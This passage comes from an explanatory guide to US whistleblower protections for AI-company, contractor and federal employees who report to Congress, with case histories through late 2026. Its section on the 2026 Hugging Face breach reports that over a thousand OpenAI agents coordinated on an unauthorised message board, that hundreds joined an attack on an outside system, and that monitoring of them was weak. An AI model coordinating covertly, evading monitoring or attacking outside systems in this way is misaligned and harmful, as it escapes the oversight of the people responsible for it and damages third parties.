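Criminal investigations are more dangerous for a source. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), which concerned the Pentagon Papers, the Supreme Court allowed a grand jury to ask a senator's aide where classified documents had come from. The D.C. Circuit lets Congress withhold documents from outsiders, while the Third and Ninth Circuits let criminal investigators see them but not use them as evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017). California is in the Ninth Circuit, so a committee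 may be unable to keep documents from an AI employee there out of a federal prosecutor's hands.

### What not to send

Classified information is the clearest example of material that is too risky to send to a committee, whatever it shows. Giving it to someone without the right clearance can be a serious crime, even if that person works for Congress, so it has to go through special channels.

Export controls are easier to break by accident. Some technical information about advanced chips and other sensitive technology needs a licence before it goes abroad. Showing it to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer who emails a chip design to a committee may not know whether a congressional fellow who is a foreign national will open it. If she works in London, she may also be exporting it from Britain.

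She also cannot lawfully break into systems to get evidence. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the main federal hacking law to cover people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse access they already have. Opening an incident record with her own account is unlikely to be federal hacking, but borrowing a colleague's password to open it could be. California's computer crime law is stricter and can punish someone for knowingly copying data without permission, even if they were allowed to see it. The trade secret immunity does not excuse unlawful access.

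Model weights are dangerous to take and nearly useless to a committee. They may be the company's most valuable secret, and anyone who steals them from the employee, or from Congress, could run the model without the company's safeguards. An employee who thinks the weights are badly protected can describe who has access to them. She should be just as careful with users' conversations, which can contain names or medical details. A count of how many users received a dangerous answer is usually better evidence than one person's private chat.

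Finally, she must not lie. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, knowingly making a false statement about something important to a congressional investigation can bring up to five years in prison, even if the speaker is not under oath. In Congress, the law covers investigations and reviews under the authority of a committee or other congressional office, and some administrative matters. It might not cover an unsolicited email sent before any inquiry began, but it can cover what she tells staff once they are investigating.

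An honest mistake is not a crime under this law, but an employee risks breaking it if she presents a suspicion as fact to hold the committee's attention. The engineer was on duty for two of the nine days, so she can say that she saw the monitoring off on those two days and that a colleague told her about the other seven. If she claims to have seen all nine, the company's shift records could prove her wrong.

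## How are allegations about federal AI contracts handled?

Someone reporting on an AI company that sells to the federal government has more places to take the report, and usually better legal protection, than someone whose employer sells only to the public. Two federal statutes cover employees of federal contractors, and both list members of Congress among the people who can receive a report. Both statutes exclude most intelligence work.

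### What public money changes

A federal contract gives more committees a reason to act. If the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) buys a faulty AI tool, the Veterans' Affairs committees can investigate because they oversee the department. The Appropriations committees can ask what the department got for its money, and the main oversight committees can ask how it chose the supplier. Congress can also cut the programme's funding.

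A committee can also ask an inspector general or GAO to look into a disclosure. An inspector general can subpoena a contractor's documents, and many federal contracts let GAO examine the contractor's records. Going through them may also protect the source, since a company is less likely to suspect a whistleblower when an auditor asks for records than when a senator does.

A contract can also make a safety promise legally binding. A company that skips a test it promised in a blog post may have broken no law, but it may have committed fraud if its contract required the test and it billed the government anyway.

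### Employees of contractors

Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code protects employees of companies with federal contracts or grants, including subcontractors. Section 4701 of Title 10 is a nearly identical law for Defense Department and NASA contracts and grants. Both forbid employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is one of the five kinds of wrongdoing in the Whistleblower Protection Act. Four must involve federal contracts, grants or money: violations of law (including the rules on competing for a contract), gross mismanagement, gross waste and abuse of authority. The fifth is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

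The employee can report to a member of Congress, "a representative of a committee", an inspector general, GAO, the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency, a court or grand jury, or the agency staff who oversee the contract. She can also report to someone at her company responsible for dealing with misconduct. Staff in a member's personal office are not on the list, so she should address her message to the member.

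The protection for reports of danger could help many AI employees who do no government work, because the law does not expressly require the danger to involve a federal contract or the employee to work on one. If her company has a Pentagon contract, an engineer on a consumer chatbot could argue that the law protects her when she warns a senator about a dangerous but legal practice. The company would reply that Congress did not mean to turn a contracting law into a general safety law, and a court might agree. But the contracting law may still be her best federal argument if she has no investor fraud to report.

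An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract. The process then has several steps:

1. The inspector general has 180 days to investigate or dismiss the complaint, and can take up to 180 more if the employee agrees.
2. The head of the agency has 30 days after the inspector general's report to order a remedy or refuse one.
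3. If the agency refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, the employee has two years to sue the company in federal court, where she can ask for a jury.

The whistleblower can get her job back and recover lost pay, other damages and legal costs. The burdens of proof are essentially the same as under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

No agreement can waive an employee's rights under section 4712, but a company may still be able to keep the case out of open court by sending it to arbitration. A federal appeals court allowed a VA contractor to do this in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020).

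Confidentiality agreements are less of an obstacle to whistleblowers at companies with federal contracts than at companies without them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing* explains that federal funds cannot go to a contract that requires employees to waive their whistleblower rights. But the contracting rule behind this protects reports to investigators and law enforcement at federal agencies, so it may not cover a conversation with a senator.

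The statutes also prohibit a company from retaliating at a government official's request, unless the request was a binding order that the official had the authority to give. If the Pentagon orders a company to remove an engineer from a classified project, she may have no claim against her employer.

### Federal employees

Federal employees often see a different part of the problem than AI company employees do. An engineer may know that a model failed a test, while the official who bought it may know that the agency never asked for the results. The main law protecting the official is 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8), part of the Whistleblower Protection Act. She can give unclassified information to almost anyone, including Congress and the press, unless a statute specifically forbids its release.

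A second law, 5 U.S.C. 7211, prohibits interference with federal employees' right to give information to Congress. It has no remedy of its own, so an employee whose manager stops her from talking to a committee cannot sue under it. *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, from the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), asks Congress to let employees sue in these cases.

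A federal employee who suffers retaliation usually starts with the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates unfair treatment of federal staff. If the office closes her case or does not help her within 120 days, she can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes. She can then go to a federal appeals court, but she does not get a jury trial.

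| | Federal employee | Employee of a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) | 41 U.S.C. 4712; 10 U.S.C. 4701 for Defense and NASA |
| Is Congress a protected recipient? | Yes | Yes |
| Who investigates retaliation | Office of Special Counsel | The agency's inspector general |
| Main deadline | 60 days to appeal after the Special Counsel closes the case | Three years to complain |
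| Who decides | Merit Systems Protection Board, then an appeals court | The head of the agency, then a federal court |
| Jury trial | No | Yes, unless the case goes to arbitration |
| Remedy | Job back, back pay, damages, legal fees | Job back, back pay, damages, legal fees |
| Intelligence work | Separate laws | Separate laws |

A separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 1034, protects armed forces members' lawful communications with members of Congress and inspectors general. A soldier reporting to them that an AI tool misidentifies targets would rely on this law.

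### A flawed AI tool at Veterans Affairs

A recent court case shows how slow the system for federal employees can be. It concerns a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a technologist who joined the VA in October 2020 to help shorten veterans' waits for disability benefit decisions. The VA had an AI tool that it expected to save three to five days per decision and $1.5 million in labour costs.

The fellow tested the tool and told his supervisor in March 2021 that the claimed gains were false. He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool delayed them by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases. The VA let him publish a blog post about the problems, but brought the tool back in a new version that used the same underlying classifier. He complained to the chief technology officer in May. In July the department withdrew the tool because it probably did not reduce waiting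 times. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract, according to *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026). He lost his job on 7 July, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

The Merit Systems Protection Board dismissed his appeal without deciding whether the VA had retaliated. On 22 September 2026, more than five years after he lost his job, the Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal. It held that his allegations of gross mismanagement were detailed enough for the case to proceed, and the case is still undecided.

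The fellow complained inside the department, and Santiago does not mention any report to Congress. But the ruling is useful to others who report on federal AI, including contractors' employees, whose statutes also use the term "gross mismanagement". The fellow had measurements from hundreds of thousands of real claims, and the court found it plausible that the error was serious and "not debatable among reasonable people". A source who tells a committee that an agency's AI tool "doesn't work" should also say how she measured it, because an agency can easily call a disagreement about AI a difference of opinion.

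### How well enforcement works now

Enforcement looks weak for federal employees, although the agencies responsible dispute this. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in February 2025, and two cabinet members then served in turn as acting head. The Senate confirmed Charles Baldis as the permanent head in August 2026.

The office investigates retaliation against whistleblowers, and it can order an agency to investigate the wrongdoing they report. In the 2025 fiscal year, it sent 27 of 2,535 disclosures to agencies for investigation, according to a law firm's analysis that POGO cites. It also lowered its target from 60 referrals in 2024 to 20 in 2026. Meanwhile, disclosures from federal employees rose from 906 in 2012 to 1,757 in 2024, according to official figures cited by PEER, another advocacy group.

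The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) nevertheless calls that year one of the office's most productive. Baldis's *OSC delivered record results for federal employees in fiscal 2026* makes a similar claim about the following year, despite a government shutdown that sent staff home for 43 days. Both accounts could be accurate even if the office handles disclosures poorly, because it also handles retaliation complaints, political activity by officials and the job rights of military personnel.

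The office must order an investigation only if it finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing. Many of the 2,508 disclosures it did not refer probably fail that test, so the 27 referrals do not show that it ignored that many good cases. But a lower target is hard to justify when the number of disclosures is rising.

A referral can still be worthwhile, partly because the results go to Congress. The Office of Special Counsel's *Press Releases* (2026) describe one disclosure that improved access to mental health care at a VA hospital in Missouri and another that led the Internal Revenue Service to restore its checks on foreign-owned property. A federal employee with evidence about an AI contract could use the same process, but should not wait for it to finish before writing to a committee.

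Whistleblowers who go to the Merit Systems Protection Board after the Special Counsel file individual right of action appeals. The board's regional and field offices decided 512 of these in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). They dismissed 330, settled 88 and ruled on the merits of only 94.

An employee who loses at this stage can ask the board itself to review the judge's decision, but the board may be unable to. It has had only two of its three members since October 2025. In about 40 percent of appeals from its judges, one of the two has withdrawn over a possible conflict of interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026). In those cases, the judge's decision stands by default.

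This hurts whistleblowers most, because the acting chairman, Henry Kerner, is a former Special Counsel and had withdrawn from more than 100 cases by April 2026, nearly all of them about whistleblower retaliation. A spokesman for the board said that many of the cases came from a backlog and that the rate was not normal. A third member would largely solve the problem.

A rule the administration finalised in February 2026 could weaken protection further. It lets the administration move officials who influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. Officials who decide how an agency uses AI could plausibly fall into this category. POGO says officials in it would lose access to both the Special Counsel and the board, and would have to rely on their own agencies to protect them. The rule faces a legal challenge.

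In July the government also finalised rules that move several types of appeal from the board to the Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal employment policy and answers to the president (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*). It is unclear how much these rules affect whistleblowers.

Contractors' employees do not go through the Special Counsel or the board, but they must first rely on inspectors general. Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A court later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reverse them. POGO reports that the Defense Department has stopped accepting anonymous complaints and introduced penalties for "frivolous" ones.

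A contractor's engineer can go to court even if a slow or timid inspector general delays her. This gives her a stronger route than a federal official working on the same project. POGO wants Congress to give federal employees similar access to the courts. It also supports the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which has passed the Senate and a House committee but will lapse on 3 January unless the House passes it.

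### Classified information

Web forms are unsuitable for classified information because they run on ordinary networks. Submitting classified information through one creates legal risk for the source and could force the office to quarantine its computers. This is true even if the form has no warning against classified content, as with the one used by Democrats on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

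The lawful way to report secret information depends on whose it is. For intelligence matters, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the House and Senate Intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the report or passes it on inaccurately, the whistleblower can contact the committees directly, but must first tell the head of the agency and follow instructions for doing so securely.

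An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or violation of law, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. An analyst could use this process to report that an AI system searched Americans' messages without legal authority, but probably not to argue that intelligence agencies should not use AI for surveillance at all.

The process also depends on the people it is meant to expose. POGO cites an allegation that Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, blocked for several months a complaint intended for Congress. Gabbard denies this. Contractor employees working for intelligence agencies cannot use sections 4712 or 4701. Another law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, forbids retaliation against them for lawful reports to an inspector general or the Intelligence committees, but leaves enforcement to the executive branch.

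Using the right channels first does not protect a whistleblower from later prosecution. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), reported his concerns about a surveillance programme to his supervisors, two inspectors general and the Intelligence committees. When nothing happened, he gave unclassified information to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010 and later dropped most of the charges, as Milko and Eoyang (2018) recount in *Congress Should Lay Out the Welcome Mat for Whistleblowers*.

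Whistleblowers can report other classified matters, such as a fault in an Army system, to the Defense Department's inspector general. The Armed Services committees also have cleared staff and secure rooms. The law protects federal employees who give Congress some classified information, as long as no intelligence agency classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. Section 4712 gives contractors' employees no new right to disclose classified information.

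In her first message to a committee, a source should say only that she has classified information about a defence programme and needs a secure way to discuss it. She should not summarise the problem, because the summary may be classified too.

### The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies

On 1 May 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements to use AI from eight companies on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements allow "lawful operational use" on Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Level 6 handles secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

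Congress knows little about the terms of the contracts. In a letter of 6 July to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Warren (2026) complained that the department had given "virtually no details" about them. She requested their full text and asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms, what limits applied to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and how the department tested the models.

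An employee who has seen one of these agreements could tell a senator's cleared staff which clause to request, or tell them that the text lacks a limit the company described in public. Many employees may be willing to do so. More than 600 at Google signed an open letter against the classified work before the company agreed to it, according to *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026). But signing the letter does not show that an employee knew of wrongdoing, and opposing military AI is not in itself a protected disclosure.

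The phrase "lawful operational use" makes the law harder to apply. If the Pentagon uses a model to help choose targets, that may be lawful and allowed by the contract even if the model's maker dislikes it. An engineer would have a stronger case if she reported that the company had hidden the model's error rate, or that the department had ignored a contractual requirement to test it. She could also argue that an unreliable targeting tool is a substantial and specific danger to public safety, although a court might doubt whether "public" includes people in a foreign war zone.

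She would also need to check three things about her own position:

- **Whether her company has a contract.** Section 4701 protects employees of a company that the department has awarded a "contract". On the day of the announcement, some of the eight were still finalising details. The Pentagon also buys new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which are not ordinary procurement contracts. OpenAI's $200 million defence deal of June 2025 was one of these, so a company in this position might argue that section 4701 does not apply.

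- **Whether she learned of the problem through intelligence work.** The department says the agreements support intelligence as well as warfighting. If she found the fault while working for the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, section 4701 would not protect her. If she found the same fault while working for the Army on a matter unrelated to intelligence, it could.

- **Whether she could do her job without a clearance.** In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the reasons for denying a security clearance. Courts have generally been just as reluctant to review these decisions. An engineer who loses her clearance may lose her job even if her employer wants to keep her.

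### Suing under the False Claims Act

If an AI company cheats the government, an employee may be able to sue it on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. The company can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties. The person who sued typically receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. The Act separately bans retaliation and provides double back pay to employees who lose wages because of it.

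The whistleblower has to file the lawsuit under seal, so the company does not learn about it while the Justice Department investigates. The seal lasts at least 60 days and often years. It covers the lawsuit and not the underlying facts, so she can usually still tell a committee that the company faked a test, but she must not say that she has sued. Even a careful disclosure could alert the company, so her lawyer should talk to the Justice Department before she contacts the committee.

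In *State Farm v. United States ex rel. Rigsby* (2016), two insurance adjusters sued State Farm over false flood claims after Hurricane Katrina. While the case was under seal, they met a congressman, who later criticised the company publicly. He did not mention the lawsuit, but the adjusters' lawyer had told journalists about it. The Supreme Court held that breaking the seal does not require a judge to dismiss the case, but left judges free to do so or to impose lesser penalties.

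An employee who goes to Congress first risks losing a later False Claims Act lawsuit. A court must generally dismiss the case if a congressional hearing, a GAO report or the news media has already made substantially the same allegations public. The government can object to the dismissal, and an "original source" of the information can still sue, but the employee would have to prove that she qualifies. A private conversation with committee staff should not count as public, but she cannot control when the chair holds a hearing. Filing the lawsuit before a committee publishes anything is therefore usually safer.

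Congress's involvement can also affect whether a whistleblower wins her lawsuit. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government knows a supplier broke a requirement and pays anyway, this is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter. If a committee tells the Pentagon that a company skipped a required safety test and the Pentagon keeps paying, the company will use those payments in its defence. The committee may find the payments at least as worrying as the skipped test.

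### GAO's FraudNet

FraudNet is the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) hotline for reporting fraud, waste and mismanagement of federal money. Anyone can use it, including outside researchers and people who want to stay anonymous. Both contractor whistleblower statutes cover reports to GAO, so a contractor's engineer has the same protection when reporting to GAO as when reporting to a senator.

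FraudNet often passes an allegation to an inspector general or to GAO's own auditors instead of investigating it. It therefore suits someone who knows that an agency wasted money on an AI tool but not which committee to contact. A source who wants a quick answer, or who thinks the inspector general is part of the problem, would do better to contact a committee directly. A source can also do both and give the committee the FraudNet reference number so that its staff can ask GAO about the case. Like a web form, FraudNet is not suitable for classified information.

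### Two disclosures about federal data

The two best-known recent disclosures to Congress about federal computer systems concern access to data, not AI. Both involve the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

In April 2025, Daniel Berulis, an IT specialist at the National Labor Relations Board, sent a disclosure to the Senate Intelligence Committee and the Office of Special Counsel. He alleged that DOGE staff had obtained broad access to the agency's systems, that about 10 gigabytes of data had left the network, and that someone using a Russian internet address had then tried to log in with one of the new DOGE accounts. The possible foreign intrusion made the disclosure relevant to the Intelligence Committee, which has no obvious connection to a labour agency.

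The agency denied that DOGE had gained access and said its own investigation had found no breach. Gerry Connolly, then the senior Democrat on House Oversight, asked inspectors general to investigate. POGO reports that Berulis also found a threatening note on his door, with photographs of him walking his dog, apparently taken by a drone.

That August, Charles Borges, the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, alleged in a disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel and members of Congress that DOGE staff had copied a database of more than 300 million people's Social Security records to a cloud server without proper security controls. He did not claim to know that anyone had stolen the data. The agency said the server was secure and that it knew of no breach. Borges resigned within days, saying the agency had made it impossible for him to do his job.

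Mike Crapo, the Republican chair of the Senate Finance Committee, asked the agency for an explanation, and its commissioner replied that nobody had accessed or shared the database without authorisation. Democratic staff on the Senate Homeland Security Committee published a report in September that supported Borges's concerns. In January 2026, the Justice Department told a court that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. Borges had reported a different incident, but this one made the agency's earlier assurances harder to trust.

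## What has followed from AI allegations brought to Congress?

Members of Congress have responded to most of the well-known allegations about AI companies with letters or hearings. The letters and hearings have rarely produced internal company documents, and none appears to have led to a federal law by early December 2026. In several cases, the insider never contacted Congress, and members learned of the allegation from the news or social media.

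### OpenAI's agreements (2024)

The complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements reached Congress through a letter to the SEC. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers represented by Stephen Kohn asked the SEC's chair to investigate. They objected to the consent requirement and alleged that the agreements also made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave reporters a copy of the letter.

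That month, a group of Democratic senators asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how the company was keeping its public safety commitments. They wanted answers by 13 August, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Kohn thought the requests were "not sufficient" to undo the agreements' chilling effect, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers From OpenAI*.

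OpenAI replied to the Democratic senators at the end of July. It repeated a pledge to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety and said it had dropped its non-disparagement terms. But OpenAI had announced that change in May, after press coverage and before the senators wrote, so the press deserves more credit for it than the senators do.

Grassley sent OpenAI his own letter on 1 August. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, he gave the company until 15 August to provide records of changes to the agreements, employees' requests to make disclosures and any SEC investigations. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and the SEC has not announced any action over the agreements. The clearest result came nine months later, when Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

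### The insiders' hearing (2024)

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, heard public testimony from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

Saunders's allegation was the easiest to check. He testified that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. A committee could have tested this by asking for the company's access records and security reviews, but none appears to have done so publicly.

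Grassley introduced his bill eight months after the hearing, and it protects reports of this kind of security weakness. The hearing may have influenced the bill, but nobody seems to have documented a connection, and the complaint about OpenAI's agreements had already given him a reason to legislate.

### Meta and children (2025)

In 2025, a group of current and former Meta employees gave Congress internal documents through Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers. They alleged that the company had suppressed research on the dangers children face in virtual reality. The Washington Post reported on the documents on 8 September, after Congress had received them privately. The next day, two of the researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to the same Judiciary subcommittee, now chaired by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

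The case concerned headsets rather than AI, but the researchers' position resembled that of safety staff at an AI developer. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager then told the team to delete the recording.

Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies for its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety. This is only a partial answer, because a company can approve many studies and still tell researchers not to record the worst findings. Drafts of the studies written before the lawyers saw them would be better evidence.

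The hearing does not appear to have produced a law. A year later, Scripps News reported that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had repeatedly stalled.

In August 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired a different Judiciary subcommittee, opened another investigation of Meta after press reports that its chatbots had held "sensual" conversations with children, according to Sun Times News' *Hawley launches investigation into Meta*. The next month he held a hearing at which parents testified, one of them under the alias "Jane Doe", according to his office's *ICYMI: Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025). An alias could also help an AI employee who is willing to testify but afraid of publicity, though her employer might still recognise her.

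Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded documents about chatbot policies from other companies (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). In October, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation (2026)

Jacob Coxon wrote in a public post on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In the post, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he had first raised his concerns with his managers at Anthropic and had considered moving to safety work there.

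Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent.

Lawmakers reacted more widely than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) that one House Democrat urged Congress to "act with urgency".

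Anthropic said it would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and that it wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases.

Coxon's post gave Congress the judgement of someone who had helped build the technology, but it did not identify a hidden test or broken rule that a committee could investigate. That week, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, as its House sponsor. They had probably begun work on it before Coxon resigned.

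Coxon does not appear to have testified to Congress. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that developers needed to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send representatives after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach (2026)

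Congress learned of the Hugging Face breach from the companies involved and then from published research. In late August, researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings from six days at OpenAI examining what its agents had done. They found that more than 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

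By then, members had already written to OpenAI. On 3 August, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A week later, Rep. Greg Casar led a larger group in requesting the incident logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026).

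OpenAI answered Rep. Greg Casar on 31 August, a week after his deadline. In a follow-up letter, he noted that OpenAI had referred him to its own reports, a conference presentation and the work by METR and Redwood. He called the reply insufficient and complained that it did not include the logs, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports instead that OpenAI provided some of the logs.

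Hawley opened his inquiry on 9 September as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's disaster management subcommittee. In a letter to Altman, he asked 16 questions and requested documents, all due by 1 October. He asked why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw signs of rogue activity. He also asked for every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

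Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and accused the company of redacting important details, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). METR and Redwood had not established when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour. An employee who was on duty that week could tell Hawley's staff who saw the warnings and when.

The same day, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a separate letter that relied on newspaper reports and outside research. Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had reportedly limited METR and Redwood to data from one week of the operation. He added that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts and that the operation might be broader than the company had acknowledged.

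As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered Hawley's 16 questions. In a public statement, its spokesperson said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. OpenAI may have answered Hawley privately, since neither side has to publish the correspondence.

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline for OpenAI's answers, so senators may not have had them when they prepared their questions. He said Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president, Chris Painter, called for more public information about AI incidents.

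Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause and promoted legislation he was planning, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Krishnan reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, dismissed the Senate investigation as a mild concession to opponents of the industry. That may be too harsh, because Hawley asked detailed questions and disagreed with much of his own party. But his subcommittee does not appear to have subpoenaed OpenAI.

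California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models, and the company said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta can enforce California law, so OpenAI risked more by ignoring him than by missing a senator's deadline.

Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January. Maggie Hassan, who will probably chair the full committee, could take up his unanswered questions at the AI hearing she has promised.

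### The dismissals at OpenAI (2026)

Around the time of Hawley's hearing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Congress learned from the press of the allegation that the company had punished whistleblowers. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had accused three unnamed researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A Journal reporter then identified them, according to Common Dreams.

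OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. After they disputed this in an open letter, the company said on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had discussed. It did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, in a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

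The researchers say the stated reasons were a pretext. They wrote that they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that they were not the source of a leak to the news site The Information. Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

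Balesni said the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property and invited it to put any specific concerns in writing. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

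OpenAI reportedly dismissed the employees after checking their personal phones. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. That setting does not prove they shared anything confidential, and it may have erased messages that would have supported their denial.

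The public evidence does not settle who is right. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, all three had recently voiced alarm about AI in public, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he was allowed to say so. His comment supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerated criticism, but the company could have tolerated public posts and still objected to close contact with outside investigators. OpenAI could strengthen its case by identifying the information it says the researchers mishandled, without revealing its contents.

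On the day of the Journal's report, Casar said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers." On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information.

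In the same letter, Casar and his colleagues cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its August reply to Casar, and he could point out the omission only because someone had told the newspaper about them.

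On the day of Casar's letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance when it replayed the incident. The statement did not answer the questions about the dismissals, and no reply to the letter appears to be public as of early December.

As minority members, Casar and his colleagues could not compel OpenAI to answer their questions. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, so from January he can ask its expected chair, Robert Garcia, to subpoena OpenAI for the answers.

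### Would the law protect the three researchers?

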